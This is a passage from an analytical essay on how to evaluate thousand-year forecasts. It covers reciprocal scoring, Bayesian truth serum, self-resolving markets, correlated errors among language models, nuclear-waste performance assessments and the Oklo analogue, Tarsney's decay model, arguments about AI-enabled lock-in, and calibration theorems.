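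Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news, which might also explain the agreement. The forecasters were also too optimistic about deaths. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, a figure the country passed before October.

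Those totals don't test the estimates for individual policies, most of which the country never adopted as described. Later research on similar policies supported the estimate that banning large gatherings had little effect, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

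In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The most common reason was that they expected their own team's median to be close to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can reward such opinions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so it scores well when it is "surprisingly common".

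Suppose the body asks many historians whether tradable shares in public assets usually end up with a few owners. Each historian's research points to yes or no. They all start out believing that the research points to yes for either 40% or 10% of historians, and that these two possibilities are equally likely.

A historian whose own research points to yes now considers the 40% case more likely, at 80%, and predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% will say yes. One whose research points to no gives the 40% case a probability of 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

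| Actual share saying yes | Average predicted share | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

In the first case "yes" wins even though most historians say no. Each historian also expects a higher score from answering honestly. A historian with evidence for yes expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 from saying yes and −0.12 from saying no. One with evidence for no expects 0.02 from saying no and −0.33 from saying yes. Honesty scores better because people who have seen something reasonably think it is more common than other people do.

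A separate score rewards the predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the method to train language models and cites Prelec's proof that honest predictions maximise this score if everyone else is honest and the group is very large.

The serum rewards honest answers, which may still be wrong. If all the historians had studied the same few unrepresentative privatisations, "yes" could be surprisingly common but false. A related method for AI, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), scores a model by how much its answer helps an expert predict other models' answers. A wrong answer could also score well under this method if many models make the same mistake.

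### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from *p* to *q* receives

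*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A forecaster who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.06 if the last forecast is 0.7 and loses 0.06 if it is 0.4. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too few people come after them to judge their work.

Later forecasters learn from earlier ones, so someone could exaggerate to pull the last forecast towards certainty, where agreement scores higher. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, if enough forecasters with private information come later. This information must be independent given the outcome, so that once the outcome is known, knowing one forecaster's information doesn't help predict another's. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and reasons perfectly.

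How many later forecasters are enough depends on how good their clues are. Suppose each has a single yes-or-no clue. By one of the paper's formulas, the numbers below ensure that a forecaster expects the last forecast to be within one percentage point of its own honest belief, whatever it reports:

| Each clue is right | Later forecasters |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 21 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 51% | about 3,500 |

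Clues about who will control the stars in 1,000 years are probably closer to the bottom of this table than the top, and there may not be thousands of independent clues.

Srinivasan and colleagues haven't tested the design on people, and they call such tests the most important next step. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), expresses doubt that a simpler version, an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price, would work. It describes such a market as a bubble because nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth.

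### When everyone expects the same mistake

All three methods can reward a shared error. Suppose a forecaster believes the right probability for equal shares is 0.1, but expects the other group to say 0.6 because most people trust the good intentions behind the rule. Under reciprocal scoring, that forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25, the squared gap, for honestly reporting 0.1 and no penalty for reporting 0.6.

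Karger and colleagues reply that two groups with excellent records are unlikely to share a bias. Superforecasters were well calibrated on many subjects, so someone who bet that they were all biased would usually lose money. A shared error would also have to survive research and argument in two separate groups. This is a good reply for mistakes that short-range questions expose, such as ignoring base rates, but it is much weaker for assumptions that make no difference until long after the questions resolve. Even at short range, superforecasters made the same mistake about AI progress, and both pandemic teams had excellent records.

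Forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster who does reports a weighted average of their own belief and the forecast they expect from others. The forecaster in the example reports 0.35 if the prize matters as much to them as the truth, and 0.475 if the prize matters three times as much. Larger prizes are meant to encourage more work, but in this model they also pull the forecast towards the shared mistake.

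*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and existential risks. This is reasonable when the alternative is no reward at all, since people probably work harder when someone will score them. But evidence that forecasters worked hard is not enough for a body that wants to know whether the 0.6 is right.

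### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two copies of the same AI would predict each other almost perfectly, so the body would learn almost nothing from their agreement. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

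Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions they still get wrong each have one especially tempting wrong answer. Independent people would often choose that answer too, so the figures don't show that shared training text explains all the agreement.

Whatever the cause, shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known which one without an answer key. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Consensus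 is Not Verification* that polling did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

Agreement between models is more informative in mathematics than on yes-or-no questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was the best available way to choose among 12 solutions to a problem. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that reach the same number are probably right, whereas models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer.

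*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like one forecaster with some added noise. That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently gave random answers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their forecasts would be uncorrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

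Spiro's figures for bias are more convincing. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The average of the three forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. These models are old, and current ones may not share that bias.

### How different the forecasters would have to be

Averaging helps only when forecasters make different mistakes. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average squared error of 0.45 and a variance of 0.09, so their average, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.36. Two forecasts of 0.6 give the same result. More variance therefore doesn't help if it comes from individual forecasts getting worse.

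Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model but the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact numbers.

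Douven (2026) found something similar in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, using 15 models without search tools on 94 questions that resolved after their training ended. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. A formula that weighted the models by their results on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. The weights depended on how independent each model's errors were, and hardly at all on its accuracy. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. But nobody could calculate such weights for 1,000-year forecasts, because none have resolved.

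The formula for linked backtest questions also gives a rough idea of how much diversity a panel needs, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI estimates. The table shows how many independent forecasters a group is worth, depending on how strongly its members' errors are correlated:

| Average correlation | Ten forecasters are worth | Any number is worth at most |
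|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

So getting even the 21 independent clues in the easiest market example would require a correlation below about 0.05. Adding models of the same kind wouldn't achieve that. The body would need AIs with different training texts and methods, and it should keep them apart until they have answered. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some small open models discussed false claims in groups and became confident that they were true.

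The body could also choose AIs whose errors on resolved questions have little in common, preferably questions about how institutions change. Even then, two AIs that make different mistakes about next month's elections could have learned the same view of concentrated power from the same history books.

Using people for one group and AIs for the other would probably help, but much of what language models learn comes from people. Spiro found that human forecasters' and models' average errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, but the correlation disappeared on later questions. Five subject areas are also too few to establish a general pattern. Still, if people and models do share assumptions about institutions in the distant future, they could agree on 0.6 for the same bad reason.

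## Judging the model behind the forecast

Forecasters who share an assumption can agree with one another and all be wrong, so the body would like evidence other than agreement. Such evidence exists for some very long forecasts, such as astronomers' lists of solar eclipses up to the year 3000. People trust these lists without asking for a track record at horizons of 1,000 years, because the same laws of motion also account for eclipses that ancient observers recorded and for the paths of spacecraft today.

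Eclipses are unusually easy to forecast. Forecasts about buried nuclear waste are a closer precedent for the thousand-year forecast, because they depend on what people do as well as on rock and water. US regulators have had to decide whether to accept such forecasts over 10,000 years and even a million years. The scientists who advised them treated forecasts about the rock very differently from forecasts about people.

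### Rules that cover a million years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from nuclear weapons work in a layer of salt 655 metres underground. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a "reasonable expectation" that releases will stay within limits for 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limits must be below 1 in 10, and of exceeding them tenfold, below 1 in 1,000. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) gives the original goal as no more than 1,000 extra deaths worldwide in that time.

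Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, was the proposed site for more dangerous waste from power stations and weapons production. EPA first chose 10,000 years there as well. But Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose National Research Council had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The highest risk might come after tens or hundreds of thousands of years. By EPA's account, a federal court rejected the 10,000-year period in 2004 because it did not follow the Academy's advice. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) set a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until year 1,000,000. International bodies recommend 100 millirem as the most that a person should receive in a year from all artificial sources except medicine.

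The Council thought that scientists could assess most physical and geological aspects of Yucca Mountain for about a million years, roughly as long as the geology there should remain stable. But it thought they could not analyse how human society would behave over very long periods. In particular, it found no way to estimate how often people in the far future would drill into the waste. It therefore advised EPA to leave that frequency out of the overall risk and have engineers calculate what would happen to the repository if someone did drill.

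The project's history supports this division. The US government halted work on Yucca Mountain around 2010, mainly for political reasons, before any waste arrived. Scientists had spent decades studying how the mountain would behave over hundreds of thousands of years, but they could not have used that work to predict whether the government would continue the project after the next election.

### How a performance assessment works

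The forecasts that regulators judge come from a performance assessment. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the one for the New Mexico site. Engineers list the events and processes that could affect the waste. They drop those that have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, and those that would barely change how much radioactive material escapes. They combine the rest into scenarios, give each a probability, and use computer models to calculate how much would escape. They enter uncertain quantities as probability distributions. According to *Expert judgment as input to Waste Isolation Pilot Plant performance-assessment calculations*, experts supply some of these where there is too little data.

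Here is a made-up assessment, in which a release of 1 is the legal limit:

| Scenario | Probability over 10,000 years | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody drills into the waste | 0.90 | 0 |
| One or two boreholes | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Many boreholes | 0.0045 | 3 |
| A borehole connects the waste to brine under pressure | 0.0005 | 20 |

The chance of exceeding the limit is 0.005, below the permitted 0.1. The chance of exceeding it tenfold is 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, so the site passes. If drilling were three times as likely, the chance of exceeding the limit tenfold would be 0.0015 and the site would fail, even though the rock was the same.

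The real site depends on people in a similar way. Hora and colleagues cite earlier calculations in which no radioactive material left the undisturbed repository for 50,000 years. That made human intrusion the main way the site could fail, and nobody knows how to model it. EPA dealt with this partly by issuing guidance that engineers needn't assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years, or consider any intrusion more severe than drilling. These assumptions let a regulator reach a decision, but they aren't evidence of what people will do.

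### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

Sandia National Laboratories, which was assessing the New Mexico site, tried to forecast intrusion there. It recruited 16 experts in fields such as law, physics, sociology and futures research, and divided them into four teams. The experts visited the site, received some training in estimating probabilities, and each spent about two weeks on the problem. All four teams doubted that the United States would control the site for 10,000 years. Two teams suggested considering an unmarked site, because warning markers might attract people.

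Hora and colleagues converted the answers into approximate probabilities of at least one intrusion in 10,000 years:

| Team | Type of intrusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1% |
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 4% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 7% |
| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20% |
| Boston, three members separately | Wells for injecting waste | 1%, 29% and 82% |

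The range from 1% to 20% exaggerates the teams' disagreement because they defined intrusion differently, and Hora and colleagues sensibly declined to average the figures for the same reason. Hora and colleagues also had less confidence in the estimates for injection wells, which they received by letter without reasons. But even among three members of one team, who had heard the same briefings and studied the problem together, one thought an event was about 75 times as likely as another did.

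Examining a model can reveal errors in its forecast, as the Washington B team's calculation shows. For the first 200 years, the team gave a probability of 0.7 that resource prices would rise. Assuming that no government prevented it, the team gave a 0.4 chance of drilling for gas if prices rose and 0.2 if they didn't, for a total of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34. The team also gave a 0.2 chance that government control would be ineffective, so the probability of drilling above the waste is 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.068, and the probability of no drilling is 0.932. But a few lines later the report uses 0.728 as the probability of no drilling. The mistake seems to come from multiplying 0.34 by 0.8, the chance that control is effective. It makes the expected number of boreholes four times too high.

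A reader can find that error with a calculator, without waiting 200 years, but could not have found it from the forecast of 0.068 alone. This is a good reason for the body to ask an AI for a full assessment that lists the ways one holder could come to dominate and includes calculations other people can rerun. But rerunning the calculations can't show whether 0.2 was a good estimate for the failure of government control.

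A list of scenarios can also miss the one that happens. On 14 February 2014, about 15 years after the New Mexico site opened, a drum of waste burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. A small amount of plutonium and americium reached the surface, and the site received no new waste shipments for more than three years. The 10,000-year assessment covers the time after the site closes, so the accident doesn't refute it. The chemistry was ordinary, but the use of the wrong litter was a surprise. Hora and colleagues had warned that nobody could think of every kind of intrusion, so the analysis would always be incomplete.

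### A natural reactor in Gabon

Geologists can test parts of their models on natural analogues, which are places where a similar process has already happened naturally. The best known is Oklo, in Gabon. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from the mine there contained slightly less uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, than normal. About two billion years ago the ore contained much more of it, and groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to start natural nuclear reactors. These ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced much the same waste as a nuclear power station.

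Most of the plutonium stayed close to where it formed until it decayed, as did many of the other heavy elements. Much of the caesium and strontium, and most of the gases, escaped. A chemist can compare this pattern with a model's predictions for each element, so one site provides many separate checks.

Oklo is weaker evidence than its age suggests. The rock there differs from the salt in New Mexico and the volcanic rock of Yucca Mountain. There is also a selection effect, because if groundwater had washed away other natural reactors, nobody would know about them.

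Institutions also have historical analogues, but these are less reliable than the analogues for chemical processes. The papacy shows that an institution can last for well over 1,000 years. But it is weak evidence about a new institution's chances of doing so, because we remember the papacy partly for its age. A fair sample would include all the religious offices, leagues and treaties that started with similar ambitions, such as the Treaty of Perpetual Peace that England and Scotland signed in 1502. The two countries were at war again in 1513. Chemical elements also behave as they did two billion years ago, while the institutions that might govern star systems could include AI systems unlike anything in the historical record.

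### Why a good fit doesn't verify a model

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result. Different models can also give the same result. It is a fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because its predictions matched the measurements.

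In a groundwater model, for example, the speed of water through rock is proportional to the rock's permeability (how easily water flows through it) divided by its porosity (the share of the rock that is open space). If an engineer doubles both numbers, the predicted speed stays the same, so a test that times dye moving between two wells couldn't distinguish the two versions. But of the two numbers, only permeability affects the amount of water flowing through the rock, so one version has twice as much water available to carry waste away. The two series that had equal errors after one year and very different ones after a century present the same difficulty.

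Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with observations can partly confirm a model. They think that people can evaluate models only relative to one another, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) reports that some modellers consider validation essential, some consider it impossible, and some think that tests can only prove a model wrong.

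I think the argument about verification is correct, but it doesn't help us decide which forecasts to trust, because it applies to all of them. The solar system isn't closed either, and a passing star could in principle make the list of eclipses wrong. Eclipse forecasts are still far better than forecasts of drilling, because astronomers have tested their equations in thousands of cases where a wrong theory would have failed. So the useful way to judge a model is by how many chances it has had to fail under conditions like those of the forecast. The laws of motion have had an enormous number of such chances, models of waste in salt have had a moderate number, and models of agreements between star systems have had none.

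### What physics settles about expansion

The thousand-year forecast combines a claim about physics, that star systems are easy to defend, with claims about institutions. The National Research Council's division is a reason to judge the two separately.

Some predictions about expansion into space are as secure as predictions of eclipses. If nothing travels faster than light, no settlement founded from Earth will be more than 1,000 light years away in 1,000 years. The nearest star other than the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe would take about 42 years to reach it at a tenth of the speed of light, and under five years at nine tenths.

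The achievable speed is less certain. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), based on the mass and energy required, that probes could travel at well over 90% of the speed of light. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney finds this convincing for journeys between galaxies, but notes that collisions with gas and dust may impose a lower limit within our own, and therefore assumes 10% of the speed of light. Voyager 1 travels at about 0.006%. Nobody has built a probe nearly as fast as these calculations assume, so the speed is a claim about engineering as well as physics.

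That uncertainty matters because the volume that settlers can reach grows with the cube of their speed. At 90% of the speed of light, they could reach 9³ = 729 times as much space in 1,000 years as at 10%. But the speed of light still sets a firm upper limit, and engineers could narrow the range with experiments that are possible today, such as firing dust at a shield.

The number of reachable galaxies depends on the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that nothing leaving now could reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg found that probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, but only about 100 million at half that speed. These figures assume that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion, stays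 constant. Some recent galaxy surveys have found hints that it is weakening, in which case more galaxies might be within reach. Whether it is weakening hardly affects a forecast for the next 1,000 years, since no probe will have reached even the nearest large galaxy by then.

Physics can also help with the human part of the forecast if the body follows the Council's advice on drilling. The body could assume that a holder will try to take over and ask what would follow, instead of asking how likely an attempt is. Suppose the largest holder has 1% of the resources under equal shares and 40% under first claim. To hold more than half, it would have to capture more than 49 percentage points from others in the first case and more than 10 in the second. An AI could calculate how long each campaign would take, how soon the victims would see it coming and how much energy each side could use.

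That would be useful, but it can't replace the missing probability. At Yucca Mountain, the Council could leave out the frequency of drilling and still address an important question, whether the waste would leak if people left it alone. The thousand-year forecast can't leave out human behavior in the same way, because what people do to one another is the outcome being forecast.

### How long an agreement lasts

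Tarsney offers a simple model of how the effects of a choice fade. The paper is about longtermism, the view that the effects of our choices on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. An obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney represents the objection with a yearly rate *r* of events that cancel the effect of a choice, so that it no longer matters which option people took. The probability that no such event has happened after *t* years is

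e^(−*rt*).

This calculation is nearly the same as the one for yearly risk in the thousand-year forecast, but it includes two ways a choice can stop mattering. Its effect can disappear, or the same thing would have happened anyway. Suppose an agreement to keep holdings dispersed has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, and that without it, there would be a 0.5% chance each year of people adopting a similar one. The agreement then has a 61% chance of surviving for 500 years. But the chance that signing it still matters after 500 years is only about 5%, because the two yearly chances add up to 0.6%.

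The survival of the agreement alone is hard enough to forecast. These are the results for two possible failure rates:

| Years | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 0.5% a year | How strongly survival favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 500 | 61% | 8% | 7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 55 to 1 |

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would give the agreement a 34% chance of lasting 500 years. After watching it survive for a century, they should consider the lower rate only 1.5 times as likely as the higher one, so they would be almost as unsure about the rate as before.

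More cases would help. If ten agreements each survived for a century, the evidence would favour the lower rate by 55 to 1, as much as if a single agreement had lasted 1,000 years. But all ten would have to resemble the new agreement, face independent risks of failure and come from a list made before anyone knew which would survive. Historians could look for such a list in old treaty collections, which seems to me a better use of history than citing the papacy.

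The constant rate is a simplification too. The Washington B team gave an 80% chance of effective government control over the waste site in the first 200 years. If that meant unbroken control, the yearly failure rate would be 0.11%, and at that constant rate control would have about one chance in 70,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The team gave a 33% chance of effective control after the first 200 years, presumably because a government that loses control can regain it. Recovery doesn't matter for the thousand-year forecast, which is about whether any holder *ever* passes half.

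Failure rates can also fall over time. Tarsney points out that uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If an agreement might have a high or a low rate, the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to have the low one. In the example with two equally likely rates, the annual chance of failure is 0.3% at first, 0.26% after a century without failure and about 0.15% after five centuries.

### The number that Tarsney could not estimate

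Tarsney's own application shows how much can depend on the failure rate. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction, which would do good mainly if civilization goes on to settle the galaxy. The model begins 1,000 years from now, when Tarsney assumes settlement starts.

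If settlers spread at a constant speed, the number of stars they hold grows roughly with the cube of time. The expected value of the future is then proportional to

∫ *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6/*r*⁴,

so dividing *r* by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. In the full model this holds only over some ranges, because stars are scarcer outside the Milky Way. With deliberately cautious values for everything else, preventing extinction beats public health if *r* is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, *r* has to be below about 0.0000012%.

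Tarsney sets values for the other parameters, including the number of stars, the speed of settlement and the value of a settled star. For *r*, the paper reports results for a wide range and leaves the reader to choose. It argues that *r* is probably below 1% a year, but finds no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. By contrast, the settlement speeds it considers seriously differ by a factor of about eight. This is the same division the Council made, here in a model built for a different purpose.

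The problem remains after averaging over the uncertainty. Tarsney shows that a one-in-a-million chance of both galactic settlement and a rate no higher than 10⁻⁶ makes preventing extinction about 47 times as valuable as public health. The decision then depends almost entirely on a scenario that the decision-maker considers extremely unlikely. Tarsney is uneasy about this and leaves open whether people should act on such small probabilities. An AI's forecast of the value of each allocation rule could easily have the same weakness, and a single expected value would hide it.

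### Does lock-in make the far future predictable?

A very low failure rate would make distant forecasts much easier. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make such rates possible. Past institutions changed partly because their leaders died and their successors wanted something else. An AI system doesn't age, and it can store a detailed description of goals that people can copy exactly. AI systems could also run an institution's courts, police and armies and keep pursuing those goals. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

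Copying is the strongest part of the argument, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its rules, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Every year it compares them and restores any that differ from the majority. The rules change only if at least five copies fail in the same way in one year, and the chance of even five failures is about

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012.

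The rules then have about a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

MacAskill makes a broader case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People might stop ageing and stay in power indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. Technology might reach its limits, so that no new invention would upset the balance of power. And if star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, whoever holds them first could keep them.

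If lock-in is likely, much of the thousand-year forecast depends on what happens this century. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance of lock-in by 2060 and an 80% chance that lock-in, if it happens, would keep holdings dispersed. Without lock-in, the AI expects a yearly risk of 0.2% that someone comes to dominate, which leaves a 13.5% chance that nobody does so in 1,000 years. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.135 = 0.60, and 0.56 of that comes from events in the next few decades. An AI's record at shorter horizons would be much more relevant to such a forecast, and evaluators could use intermediate questions to track whether lock-in was approaching.

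The future would become predictable only after lock-in had happened. Before then, the AI would have to forecast which arrangement will win in a period of very fast change and intense competition. That is a political forecast over decades, and human forecasters had lost most of their skill at predicting border changes by the time they were looking 25 years ahead.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, which doesn't show that anyone will choose it. Many people would resist a permanent settlement, and a group powerful enough to impose one might prefer to keep its options open. A constitution could also lock in a procedure for changing the rules, and then we could predict the procedure but not its results.

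The calculation about copies assumes they fail independently. If all nine run on the same software and there is a 0.1% chance each year that a flaw affects them all, the rules have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, however many copies there are. Keeping a text intact is also much easier than ensuring that AI systems keep interpreting it the same way in situations its writers never imagined.

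Tarsney adds that some features of society may well be prone to lock-in, but we may understand societies too poorly to say which ones. Watching an institution for a century wouldn't help much. If it were truly locked in, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it would almost certainly survive the century. But an institution with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would still have a 90% chance of surviving, so survival favours true lock-in by only 1.1 to 1. To tell the two apart, people would have to examine how the institution works, much as engineers examine a waste site. They would have no equivalent of Oklo to compare it with, because nobody has ever run an institution of this kind.

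## Whether a forecaster could pass the tests without knowledge or honesty

A forecaster can have a good record without knowing anything about the subject or saying what it believes, although the checks so far mostly assume that it does both. Economists have shown that someone who knows nothing about the weather can give calibrated forecasts of rain, and that an expert whose forecasts determine what people do can sometimes get a better score by lying. On questions that nobody can check, an AI may get no score for being honest.

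### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which decides each day whether it rains. A forecaster that never randomises loses, because Nature can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every day with a 30% forecast is then wet, and every day with a 70% forecast is dry. But if the forecaster picks its number partly by chance, and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing that number, the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as it likes in the long run.

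The forecaster only has to keep track of its own record. Suppose it gives the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. It has said 50% on 100 days, and 54 were wet, 4 more than expected. It has said 60% on another 100 days, and 56 were wet, 4 fewer than expected. Today it tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 60%.

| Weather | If the coin picks 50% | If the coin picks 60% | Average change in the total gap |
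|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | gap grows from 4 to 4.5 | gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6 | +0.05 |
| No rain | gap shrinks from 4 to 3.5 | gap grows from 4 to 4.6 | +0.05 |

Whether or not it rains, the expected gain on one number nearly cancels the expected loss on the other, and finer steps make the remainder smaller. If the gaps differ in size, the forecaster uses a weighted coin. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, because it can't rain too rarely for a forecast of 0% or too often for a forecast of 100%.

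*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a more general proof. If Nature had to announce its probabilities in advance, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded, and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that a player who randomises in a game like this doesn't need to see the opponent's plan first. So some random strategy must keep the forecaster well calibrated even without the announcement.

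This forecaster doesn't even know the base rate, unlike the base-rate forecaster in the first chapter, which was calibrated but uninformative. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* therefore recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, which rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

It is hard to know what counts as a good Brier score. A score of 0.24 is the best possible if each event has a 60% chance, but poor if a better-informed person could have predicted most of them. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules can't establish that a forecaster is right when nobody knows how predictable the world is.

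### Stricter tests

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test in a very broad class can reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. If a test gives its verdict after a finite number of forecasts and has at least a 95% chance of passing someone who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows only how the test works can also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever happens in the world. The proof uses the same game against Nature. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

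A single forecast shows why a fair test has to be lenient. If an expert correctly gives a 60% chance that nobody dominates, somebody will still dominate 40% of the time. A test that failed the expert after either outcome would be wrong at least 40% of the time, far more than the 5% a fair test allows, so it must pass the expert whatever happens. It must also pass every other forecast between 5% and 95%, including one picked at random. A test with many forecasts can be stricter, but Sandroni's theorem still applies to it.

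Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg avoided the theorem by testing the whole forecasting method, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni then showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass a test that leaves out those extra predictions and uses only the forecasts actually made, if any failing verdict comes within a finite time. Testing a whole method is easier with AI than with people, since researchers can run the same model on thousands of invented histories. However, Foster and Vohra warn that such tests can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

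Today's leading AI forecasters match superforecasters on Brier scores for hard questions, which takes real knowledge. The coin-tossing method needs a steady supply of outcomes, so an AI couldn't use it on questions about the year 3000. The theorems still matter because the body would be relying on a short-range record, and calibration in that record isn't by itself evidence of knowledge.

### Comparing rivals and limiting computation

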